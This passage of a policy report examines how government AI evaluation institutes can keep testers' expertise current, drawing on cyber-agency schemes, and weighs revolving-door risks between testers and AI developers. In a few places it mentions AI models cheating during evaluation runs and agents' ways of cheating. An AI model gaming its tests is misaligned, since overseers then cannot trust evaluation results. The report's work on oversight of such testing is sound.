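An AI institute could run a similar exercise on its own testers. A colleague would take an old evaluation and plant ten faults in it, such as a tool that fails on long files, a token limit that is far too low, a task with no legitimate solution and a log of a run in which the model cheated. The testers would have a day to find them. If they caught the faults that were common in 2024 but missed the newer ones, their managers would know what to teach. The exercise can run on an open-weight model, but someone with current knowledge has to choose the faults. Two institutes could provide that knowledge by setting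 the exercise for each other.

### Exams that expire

Britain's CHECK scheme is an example of timed recertification. Under the scheme, the NCSC approves companies to carry out penetration tests, which are attacks made with the owner's permission, on government systems and critical infrastructure. Every tester on a CHECK team must hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's own regulator. According to the council's *UK CSC update on UK CSC Professional Registration and Re-Validation Requirements* (2025), title holders must also have a valid technical certificate, which they renew every three years.

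Testers must also complete 75 hours of professional development every three years, according to *NCSC (CHECK)*, a guide from CREST, one of the two bodies that set the exams. That is about half an hour a week. In the 1960s, Thomas Jones calculated that an engineer whose knowledge had a half-life of ten years would need ten times as much study to stay current, so half an hour of courses a week could not by itself keep a tester current.

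The CHECK scheme relies more on practice. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires member companies to carry out CHECK tests regularly and to send their team leaders to at least two NCSC events a year. Companies' contracts must also allow them to give the NCSC a copy of each report. Cradduck (2025), who writes from inside a testing company, explains in *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* that the NCSC has been reviewing these reports more often and that the leader responsible for a bad one could lose CHECK status.

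Cradduck also describes a gap in the renewal rules. He says a tester whose certificate was valid when she applied for her title is covered for the next three years, even if the certificate expires before then. If she applied just before it expired, her last exam could be nearly six years old by the end of the three years. The Council's letter, published five months earlier, seems to rule this out, and Cradduck calls the matter a grey area.

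The US Defense Department similarly requires its cyber staff to have a qualification for their particular kind of work and complete at least 20 hours of professional development a year. They also have to show on the job that they can do the work, which tests abilities a classroom exam would miss.

A three-year certificate would work badly for AI testers. Someone who passed an exam in December 2023 would have stayed certified until December 2026, even though the syllabus could not have covered reasoning models, the token limits that newer agents need or the ways those agents cheat. CHECK team leaders qualify in web applications or infrastructure, so they can hold a current qualification without ever having attacked an AI agent.

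Some of what AI testers know changes slowly enough to be tested by exam. An institute could examine them on statistics, experimental design and basic network security every few years, as CHECK does with its subjects. For testing methods, the NCSC's reviews are a better model than its exams. An outside expert could judge a tester's current work by reading her latest report and rerunning part of the evaluation.

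### Part-time experts and reservists

The NCSC's Industry 100 scheme borrows specialists from companies for between one day a month and one day a week. Their employers keep paying them, and all of them need security clearance. In October 2025 the NCSC reported that 43 people had joined that year, bringing the total to a record 160. Together they would equal about eight full-time staff if everyone came one day a month, or 32 if everyone came one day a week.

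Industry 100 specialists see new attacks in their ordinary jobs and can describe them to the NCSC within weeks. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the scheme also puts people from competing companies in the same team as government staff (openparliament.ca). They can therefore learn from one another as well as from the agency. The scheme has also been quick to take on new subjects, adding expertise in AI and in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, by October 2025.

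The NCSC teams that host the secondees rated over 80% of them "valuable", "highly valuable" or "indispensable". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the hosts help to choose the secondees and do not pay their salaries. The ratings also measure the secondees' contribution to the NCSC's work, not what its permanent staff learned from them.

An AI institute could use the same arrangement. An engineer who builds agents for a living could probably tell in an afternoon that a scaffold was a year out of date. But the best candidates work for the companies the institute tests, so the institute would need strict rules on what they may see.

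Reservists also keep their ordinary jobs, but the government can call them up in an emergency. Members of the US National Guard traditionally serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year, about 39 days in total. Estonia has a volunteer cyber unit whose members mostly work in the private sector. But a large attack may hit a reservist's employer just when the government needs her.

AI institutes don't appear to have a reserve, though one could help with pre-release tests, which are urgent, short and hard to schedule. Former AISI staff already know how to use Inspect, the institute's testing software. If a developer gave AISI two weeks to test a new model, a dozen former staff could come back to check the logs for signs that the model had cheated. They would have to keep their security clearance, and the institute couldn't use anyone who had gone to work for a developer.

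### Rotation between agencies

American agencies have tried to share cyber skills by moving staff between them, with very little success. In 2022 Congress set up the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, which lets federal cyber employees work at another agency for six to 12 months. They need their own agency's permission, a good appraisal and the right security clearance. Afterwards they must return to their old posts for at least as long as they were away, so that their own agency benefits from what they learned.

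GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that only eight people had served a rotation under the Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program, although agencies had advertised at least 106 posts and employees had submitted 634 applications. The number of posts fell from at least 75 in 2023 to at least 31 in 2024, and then to none. OPM, which runs the programme, has effectively halted it and did not obtain an account on the website that was supposed to carry the next advertisements. GAO may have missed a little activity, since the Defense Department CIO's page, *Federal Rotational Cyber Workforce Program (FRCWP)*, offered rotations with a deadline of 24 April 2026.

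Many applicants did not have their agency's permission, some were ineligible because they were contractors, and others lacked the experience the posts required. The grades at which agencies advertised posts included 104 at GS-12 or above, which are fairly senior, and only five at the more junior GS-9. The programme was meant to teach new skills, but was therefore mostly open to people who were already highly skilled. Managers also found it easier to move staff within their own agency than to lend a good employee to another one. OPM identified most of these problems in October 2024 and recommended that it make changes to solve them, but did not carry them out.

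Eight rotations are too few to show whether rotation works. The failure was mostly administrative, and an AI institute could avoid much of it by arranging exchanges directly with one or two partners. For example, AISI and the NCSC could swap a machine-learning researcher and a network specialist for six months without needing a national website. An Assemblée nationale report on French cyber defence also describes moving between state services during a career as a promising way to keep cyber staff.

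Armed forces have the opposite problem, because they routinely move people. GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) reported that training for the most advanced cyber roles can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars per person. If someone spends the first 18 months of a three-year posting in training, her unit gets only 18 months of skilled work from her.

Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out operations against adversaries' computer systems, advertises a scheme that brings experienced specialists straight into military cyber roles. Recruits skip some of the training but can still expect to serve in a variety of roles. This kind of rotation would be especially harmful to an AI institute if it moved a tester away just as she had learned to recognise a broken test run.

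### Planned and unplanned turnover

ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, treats turnover as useful. In 2019 Muriel Ressiguier, a member of the French parliament, complained that 79% of its 600 or so staff were on contracts, which she considered a security weakness. In March 2021, replying to her written question *Cybersécurité, tous concernés !*, the government defended contracts of three to six years as a form of rotation that benefits everyone. It said that the agency gets skilled people, who find good jobs when they leave, and that their new employers become more secure while ANSSI gains contacts it can trust inside those companies.

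ANSSI has since grown even more dependent on contract staff. In 2025 they made up 87% of its 658 employees, or about 570 people. If all of them left after three to six years, the agency would have to replace 95 to 190 a year. The true number is presumably lower, because ANSSI can offer permanent contracts to people with rare technical skills.

ANSSI's use of short contracts was partly a necessity, although the government's answer makes it look like a choice. The government admitted that the civil service could not supply enough computing specialists and that the best people earn less at ANSSI than at large technology companies. It added that permanent contracts do not stop people from leaving. It gave no figures on whether short contracts keep the agency's skills current. A later Assemblée nationale report on the public service in general warns that high turnover can harm the quality of the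 work.

ANSSI can sustain this turnover because people outside the agency train its replacements. Universities teach network security, companies employ thousands of specialists, and newcomers can read the agency's technical guides, 28 of which it published in 2025. An AI institute that copied the three-year contracts would recruit from a far smaller group, and its guides would go out of date sooner. It would also lose more institutional memory with each departure, since few people outside the institute have tested an unreleased model.

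Cuts and budget problems remove people without any such plan. America's CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. In France, the body that oversees ANSSI could not pay all its staff for the whole of 2025 from its original budget, according to a Sénat report.

Auditors can say little about how such losses affect skills. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025) found that most federal agencies lacked good data even on the size and cost of their cyber workforce. Without that data, agencies are unlikely to know how much of their specialists' knowledge is out of date. GAO had made 64 recommendations on the cyber workforce since 2019, and agencies had yet to fully carry out half of them.

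### Attackers and defenders in one agency

People who break into networks and people who defend them can correct each other's outdated beliefs. Attackers know which alarms they worried about and which they could ignore, and defenders who have cleaned up after an intrusion know which tricks criminals actually use. In Britain, both kinds of specialist work for GCHQ, which includes the NCSC and helps staff the National Cyber Force. The American NSA also does both jobs.

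France keeps offensive and defensive cyber work apart. ANSSI's representatives told the Assemblée nationale that the agency works only on defence and is neither an intelligence service nor an investigative one. Its staff learn about attackers partly through a coordination centre where they work with the intelligence services and the military cyber command. In April 2025, that group's technical work led France to publicly attribute attacks on its territory to Russian military intelligence for the first time. The separation does not prevent agencies from sharing evidence about a particular attack, but it probably does more harm to the informal learning that happens when offensive and defensive staff work in the same room.

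There is good reason to accept that loss, because a company may be more willing to let an agency examine its network if that agency has no spies. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software may also prefer to report it to an agency that has no use for it as a weapon. An agency that both defends networks and spies has to decide whether to get a flaw fixed or keep it secret and exploit it.

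AI testing is divided in a similar way, but between governments and companies. AISI's red team invents jailbreaks, while developers can see which attacks people actually try on their products. Each could keep the other's knowledge more current by sharing records instead of conclusions. AISI's tests of companies' internal monitors are a step in that direction, because they let the red team see how some of the defences work.

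### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models over the previous months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

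American agencies had already issued a warning on 2 December. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. So the companies' researchers learned of it first, then the US government, then Britain. Most other specialists, including those who run the affected systems, heard only that a problem existed.

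Government cryptographers used to be ahead of academics. Mathematicians at GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, in the early 1970s. Academics independently published the idea a few years later, and GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997. Agencies may still know things they do not publish, and one that had already found one of these weaknesses would have had reasons to keep it secret. But the NCSC called the discovery new, and the companies made it with unreleased models.

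The British confirmation is evidence that older expertise keeps its value. Checking a mathematical attack is usually much easier than finding it, but it still takes people who know the field well. Most of their knowledge probably comes from decades of mathematics that new AI models have not made obsolete. Without these people, the government would have had to rely on the claims of two companies and an ally.

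When research is public, an agency can assess it within days, as ANSSI did that week. On 1 December Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points on which several post-quantum standards depend. These papers are unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. ANSSI published its assessment three days later. One result in the papers was a theoretical attack that would need more than 2^1000 operations on a quantum computer, far more than the best attacks already known. ANSSI compared this with the number of electrons in the universe, which it put at about 2^256. Other results strengthened confidence in a standard based on less structured lattices.

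ANSSI had some help from an outside group of cryptographers, who had seen the papers about two weeks early and published an analysis that ANSSI largely agreed with. But ANSSI's staff could check that analysis against the papers. A government without a briefing could not check claims about the undisclosed weaknesses in this way, however good its mathematicians were.

ANSSI's advice has hardly changed in years. It recommends combining well-tested cryptography with post-quantum cryptography, so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends building systems in which engineers can replace one algorithm with another. This advice does not depend on knowing which algorithm will fail. Inspect follows the same principle by keeping problems, solver and scorer separate.

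Explaining the danger to the public went less smoothly. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two American statements from 2 December, one in which three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, and another in which the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". A threat can be significant without being immediate, but many readers missed that distinction. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

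The companies found the weaknesses at a stage when AISI and CAISI sometimes have access to the same models. A government tester could in principle have found them too if she had known which problems to set, given the model enough tokens and had a cryptographer to read the answers. Britain could put AISI's testers on a team with cryptographers available to the NCSC the next time a developer offers an unreleased model.

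## The revolving door: risks, evidence and rules

Most ways of keeping a government specialist current bring her closer to the companies whose models she tests. She may have learned her skills at one of them and hope to work for another. Movement in either direction between a regulator and the companies it oversees is usually called the revolving door. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015) reports that after the 2008 financial crisis some economists, lawyers and politicians blamed it for distorting regulators' decisions in banks' favour, while others saw it as a way for agencies to attract skilled people. Studies of lawyers, patent examiners and bank regulators give each side some support. AI testers are too new and too few for a similar study.

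### Four risks and a possible benefit

Leniency towards a future employer gets the most attention. A tester who hopes to join a developer might, without being asked, word a bad finding gently or stop a test early. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose. An official who wants a job only has to notice what companies have rewarded in the past.

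Such leniency would be particularly hard to detect in AI testing. A tester who wanted a low score for a dangerous ability could set a small token limit, run each task once and skip fine-tuning. Her report would look just like one from an honest colleague using outdated methods. A second team that reran a sample of the agency's tests could catch either problem but could not tell which it had found.

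Loyalty to a former employer is a different risk. Someone who helped build a model may be slow to believe it has serious faults, and may still own shares in the company. But she could also judge the model more harshly than her colleagues do, because she knows where the company cut corners.

Confidential knowledge can also leak in both directions. A government tester may see unreleased models from several competing companies. If she then joins one of those companies, she will know which of its rivals' ideas failed, even if she never copies a document. An engineer who joins the government could let slip to old colleagues what a secret test contains.

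Shared assumptions can affect people who never change jobs. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes how this might happen at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. SEC lawyers deal constantly with lawyers who defend companies but rarely meet those who sue on behalf of investors, so they may pick up the defence side's low opinion of such lawsuits. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and turn to the agency's leaders. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes their worry as cultural bias.

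An AI tester likewise talks to developers far more often than to the hospitals and power companies that an attack would hit. The developers give her both current knowledge and the industry's assumptions, which she can't easily separate. Company leaders predicted recent AI progress better than outsiders did, so a tester who adopted their view of its pace was better informed. But she might also adopt their view of which risks are acceptable without noticing.

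Economists call the opposing argument the schooling or human capital view. It holds that an ambitious official enforces the rules harder because doing so teaches her skills and shows them to employers. For example, a red-teamer who breaks a developer's safeguards in an hour has given the developer a good reason to hire her.

### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. When the data ended, 58% still worked for the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms, which might defend clients against it, and 11% had gone elsewhere. The researchers judged how tough each lawyer had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive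 personally.

Lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, and did no worse on the other two measures. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC were the toughest. Lawyers whose future firm was at the 75th percentile for this defense work collected 28% more in damages than those whose future firm was average. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also about 7% more likely.

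Differences in ability do not seem to explain the result. If better lawyers were winning more and getting more offers, those who joined other kinds of firm should have been tougher too, and they weren't. The result also held after adjusting for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving.

There were some signs of favours. Enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. In a smaller set of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and the rest. This is some evidence against the second risk, although those lawyers came from law firms and not from the companies they prosecuted.

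The study could not cover cases that the SEC decided not to bring. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, raised this limitation in The New York Times article *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found that current and former SEC staff were in contact long before a case reached court.

The result applies better to red teaming, where success is easy to see and employers pay for the skill, than to the rest of AI testing. When an SEC lawyer wins large damages from another firm's client, the law firm that later hires her loses nothing and may gain business from companies that fear the SEC. An AI tester would be joining the company she had tested, and a finding that delays its next product costs that company money. The tester also uses much of her discretion in deciding what to look for, and deHaan and colleagues could not observe the corresponding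 stage at the SEC.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links 1,023,669 patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and the examiners to the law firms that later hired some of them. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners can't pick easy ones from firms they like.

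Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lowest estimate is the most careful because it compares each examiner's decisions about her future employer with her decisions about other firms, and accounts for each firm's overall success rate.

An examiner who simply admired a firm's work might both grant its applications and go to work there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for other signs. They found that:

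- Examiners were also more generous, by 6.2% to 11%, to other firms in the same postcode as the one that hired them.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the patent office did not.
- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

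Some of the conditions at the patent office also exist at an AI institute. Junior patent examiners have a lot of discretion because their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. Law firms also pay much better than the patent office, where an examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. The gap between AISI's salaries and AI companies' offers is far wider. There are only a few frontier developers, so a tester who might later want a job at one has reason to avoid annoying any of them.

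AI evaluation also differs from patent examination in other ways. Several people usually work on an AI evaluation and read its logs, which makes it harder for one of them to bias the result. AISI and the American centre cannot approve or block a model, so a lenient report from them is worth less to a developer than a patent. The AI Office in Brussels is more like a patent office because it can apply sanctions.

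An AI institute would also struggle to detect bias towards future employers in its own records. At the patent office, the most careful estimate of this bias is about 8.5 percentage points, on an average grant rate of 63%. A researcher would need about 470 decisions involving future employers, and as many involving other firms, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, but AISI had tested little more than 30 models by the end of 2025.

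### Bank regulators

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses CVs from a professional networking website to study the careers of US bank regulators. On his blog, the economist John Cochrane (2014) writes that the sample covers more than 35,000 people, that about 10% of them move between regulation and industry each year, and that this flow had doubled since the financial crisis.

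Lucca and colleagues found that more people moved between regulation and banking, in both directions, when enforcement in a state was intense, though far fewer left regulation than entered it. If banks were using jobs to reward leniency, regulators would be expected to leave for banks mainly when enforcement was light. They concluded that the pattern fits a "schooling" explanation better, in which tough enforcement makes a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks.

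This is weaker evidence than the patent study because it covers flows of people, not decisions. A few regulators could have gone easy on particular banks without changing the totals. It also applies poorly to AI. Banking has many detailed rules that take years to learn, while frontier AI has few binding rules outside Europe. A developer that hires a government tester mostly gains technical skill, which it would want however strict the government was.

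The study is more useful on retention. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of people who entered bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who entered in 2008. Yearly losses therefore rose from about 4% to 14%. The most educated left soonest, so agencies were losing the people who were hardest to replace.

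### Collin Burns and the American centre

Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead the American centre. He was out within days, and accounts differ on why.

The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that Burns started on a Monday and that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were reportedly concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Post also claimed that the White House acted once it realised he had worked there, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

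The Commerce Department's account does not mention Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

None of these accounts includes an allegation that Burns favoured Anthropic. If the Post's sources are right, his old job counted against him mainly because of a political quarrel that had little to do with biased testing. Federal ethics rules already offer a milder way to address worries about a former employer: they generally keep a new official out of specific matters involving that employer for a year, unless the agency gives permission. Burns could have led the centre's work on every other developer while a deputy handled Anthropic.

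The episode may do more harm to recruitment than to any single test. The engineers with the most current knowledge work at a handful of companies, any of which could fall out with a government. An engineer thinking of leaving one of them for the centre now has to consider that she might quit her job and lose the new one in the same week.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford's case was difficult because he planned to hold two posts at once. He was the founding chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. He had also written the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on AI.

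According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, and in August they agreed conditions under which he could remain chair of ARIA. He would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and nobody would use information from ARIA to the company's advantage. The public found out about the job on 2 September.

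Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called Clifford's new role "global lobbying" and the overlap "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day.

Accounts differ on how voluntary Clifford's resignation was. He said he was stepping down so that his new role would not distract from ARIA's work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from senior MPs, and that the known facts fit either version. The criticism concerned the conflict of interest itself, and neither Onwurah's letter nor these reports include a claim that he passed on information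 or steered money to Anthropic.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November, on stricter terms, while the department looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that period and had to report to the department every fortnight. Clifford had to stay out of any decision that could influence the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately helped Anthropic, even indirectly. Much of ARIA's research involves AI, so a chair who followed this last rule strictly would have had to miss a good deal of the agency's business.

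Onwurah had asked whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, which means withdrawing from the affected decisions. McDonald did not give a general answer in his letter, but he asked his officials to look at ways to strengthen the process. Officials had almost five weeks to consider the overlap in private, but their arrangement ended less than a week after it became public. The case shows that officials and MPs can judge the same safeguards very differently, but it is not evidence about AI testing, because ARIA funds research and does not evaluate models.

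### Moves between the institutes and developers

AISI has relied on people from AI companies since it began. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she helped to set up the institute. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, its chief scientist and research director until 2026, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. In 2024 the American institute also made Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, its head of AI safety.

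Moves in the other direction are harder to track because AISI describes where its staff came from but not where they go. Some of its best-known leavers have not joined developers. Several researchers are starting a non-profit, Resolution, and the Cabinet Office announced that Leung is combining her new role as vice-chair with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The year before, while she was in charge, the institute had signed a testing agreement with the company. It signed one with OpenAI on the same day. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected her decisions, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out, and suspicion alone can damage an agency. A 2011 GAO report, cited by deHaan and colleagues, warned that even the appearance of a conflict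 could undermine confidence in the SEC's enforcement.

### Recusal and divestment

Recusal is the lightest remedy and works well in a large agency, but in a small one it removes the people who know most about the company. Suppose an AI institute has ten testers, and three of them worked for the same developer within the past year. If all three sit out the tests of that developer's next model, the team loses 30% of its staff and nearly all of its inside knowledge of how the company builds its models. The institute could instead let the three explain the company's systems and suggest tests, while others choose the settings and write the conclusions.

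American law also requires officials to recuse themselves during job talks, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, so a tester who is negotiating with a developer must withdraw from matters that affect it. There are so few frontier developers that a tester talking to three of them would have little frontier work left. The rule also takes effect late, since a tester can hope for a job long before applying. Tabakovic and Wollmann found leniency among patent examiners even towards firms that never hired them.

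Divestment means selling shares or other interests that a decision could affect. If a new recruit owns £2 million of shares in her old company, a test result that cut their value by 5% would cost her £100,000, more than two-thirds of AISI's top salary. Selling the shares removes that pressure without reducing her expertise. In the US, an official who has to sell can often postpone the tax on the gain. However, shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, and an employee who leaves early may lose shares she has not fully earned. Losing them would cost some candidates more than several years of government salary.

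### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off period bars people who leave office from certain jobs or contacts for a time. The American, British and European rules restrict quite different things.

| | Main rule for people who leave | Can a tester join a developer straight away? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Permanent ban on representing others to the government on specific matters they handled; senior officials may not contact their old agency on others' behalf for a year | Usually yes |
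| Britain | For up to two years, civil servants need approval for jobs that raise a conflict, such as one with a company they dealt with officially | Only if her department agrees, perhaps after a wait |
| European Union | For two years, former staff must tell their institution about a new job; it can forbid one that relates to their last three years' work and conflicts with its interests | Only after notifying the institution, which has 30 working days to object |

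American rules mainly restrict former officials' attempts to influence the people they used to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes the lifetime ban and the one-year ban. A government tester could therefore start building models for a developer the day after she leaves, as long as she does not speak for it to the government. The one-year ban would probably not apply to her anyway, because it starts at a basic salary of just under $200,000. These rules do little to prevent leniency or leaks, although separate laws protect trade secrets.

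Britain's rules let the government delay a departing official's new job. An AISI tester has usually dealt with every large developer and seen confidential information from its rivals, so nearly any move to one would need approval. The most senior officials normally may not lobby the government for two years after they leave, and former ministers get similar advice. Rishi Sunak, who set up the institute as prime minister, took paid advisory posts with Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them until two years after he left office. The committee that set those terms closed the same month, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior officials.

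The European rule also covers contract agents, who make up much of the AI Office's technical staff. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days to a former employee's request to take a new job, the former employee may assume that it has agreed. Someone who understands the technology therefore has to read the request promptly, because a job title like "research engineer" does not show whether the work overlaps with a current investigation.

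Some restrictions on the jobs US federal officials can take after leaving government begin at a particular basic salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million federal employees and found an unusual number of salaries just below that threshold, mainly at agencies with broad regulatory powers. This suggests that some officials hold their pay down to avoid the restrictions.

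The same researchers estimated that removing all the restrictions would make regulators almost 3% more lenient and save companies about $340 million a year in compliance costs, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*. They estimated that tightening the restrictions would reduce the supply of people willing to work for the government by only 0.14%.

That last figure is an average for the whole federal workforce, most of whom have no prospect of a multimillion-dollar offer. It may not answer the usual objection, which ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) also mentions, that restrictions drive talented people away. A year's delay would cost an AI specialist with such an offer far more than it would cost a typical official. Tabakovic and Wollmann found strong evidence of leniency, but they warn that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off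 periods. These periods could put good people off joining, and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

### What a year away costs

A rule that keeps a specialist out of the field also makes her knowledge go out of date. Assuming a half-life of two years, about 71% (2^(−1/2)) of what she knew would still be current after a year away. Her knowledge of current facts would go out of date faster. The table assumes that she learns nothing while away, which is too pessimistic for anyone who can use public models at home.

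| Time away | Left with a two-year half-life | Left with a six-month half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 92% | 71% |
| 6 months | 84% | 50% |
| 1 year | 71% | 25% |
| 2 years | 50% | 6% |

If the government makes a recruit wait before she starts, her skills go out of date and the government bears the loss directly. If she has to wait after she leaves, her new employer bears most of the loss, but candidates will take that into account before they accept a government job. Former staff who come back for an urgent test would also have less to offer.

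A cooling-off period also helps against leaks, because secrets go out of date too. What a tester knows about an unreleased model loses most of its value once the model is on sale and the next one is in training. If such secrets have a half-life of six months and her general expertise has a half-life of two years, a six-month wait removes half the value of the secrets and 16% of her expertise. Another six months removes only a further quarter of the secrets' original value, and a further 13% of her original expertise. A short wait therefore gives more protection against leaks, relative to the expertise lost, than a long one.

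A six-month wait before a tester can join a developer won't fully protect secret test questions, which stay sensitive for as long as the government uses them. The agency may have to replace some when a tester leaves for a developer. The wait also does little to stop testers from going easy on a developer that might hire them, since a well-paid job six months from now is almost as attractive as one today.

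The government can pay people during the wait. Six months at AISI's top salary is £72,500. If 20 technical staff left in a year and each had to wait six months, paying them at that rate would cost about £1.5 million before pensions, or roughly 2% of the institute's yearly funding. A cheaper option is to move a tester who has given notice to work on open-weight models for her last few months. She would lose access to developers' confidential systems but would keep running experiments, so her skills would still be up to date when she left.

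### Publishing moves and rotating testers

An agency can publish where its departing staff go without losing any expertise. The SEC requires former employees to file a notice if they represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, the Project on Government Oversight counted 789 such notices in five years, some from people who had left only days before. More than half came from former enforcement staff.

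An AI institute would need a broader rule, because a tester who joins a developer's research team may never represent it to anyone. The institute could publish each senior tester's next employer, along with the developers whose models the tester had worked on in their last year. Managers and journalists could then see which old reports to recheck, though this would not prevent leniency, and the numbers would be too small for a study like the one of patent examiners. Publishing planned outside jobs before they begin would also have started the argument over Clifford in August, when he could have settled it before starting work at Anthropic.

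Rotation is meant to stop close relationships from forming. In 2004 the economist Klaus Abbink tested it with a laboratory game in which one player could pay another, who acted as an official, for a decision that harmed other people. In one version the same two players stayed together, and in the other they changed partners every round. Changing partners reduced both the bribes and the number of harmful decisions, presumably because neither player could count on the other to return a favour. The hope of a job is harder to disrupt this way, because a developer can earn a reputation for hiring friendly testers even if it meets a new one every year.

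A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to real inspections. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported that a plant met the legal standard when it didn't. For some of the 473 plants in the study, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself, but it supports rerunning a sample of AI tests and having someone other than the developer choose and pay outside auditors.

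Testers whom an institute reassigns from one developer to another should lose little current knowledge, because they remain in the field. They may gain some, since a tester who has spent a year on one company's agents will notice what another company does differently. But she loses familiarity with the first company's systems and with the people there who answer questions quickly, which matters when a pre-release test lasts only two weeks. An institute could assign two testers to each developer for two-year terms and replace one each year, so that the other always has at least a year's experience with that company's models.
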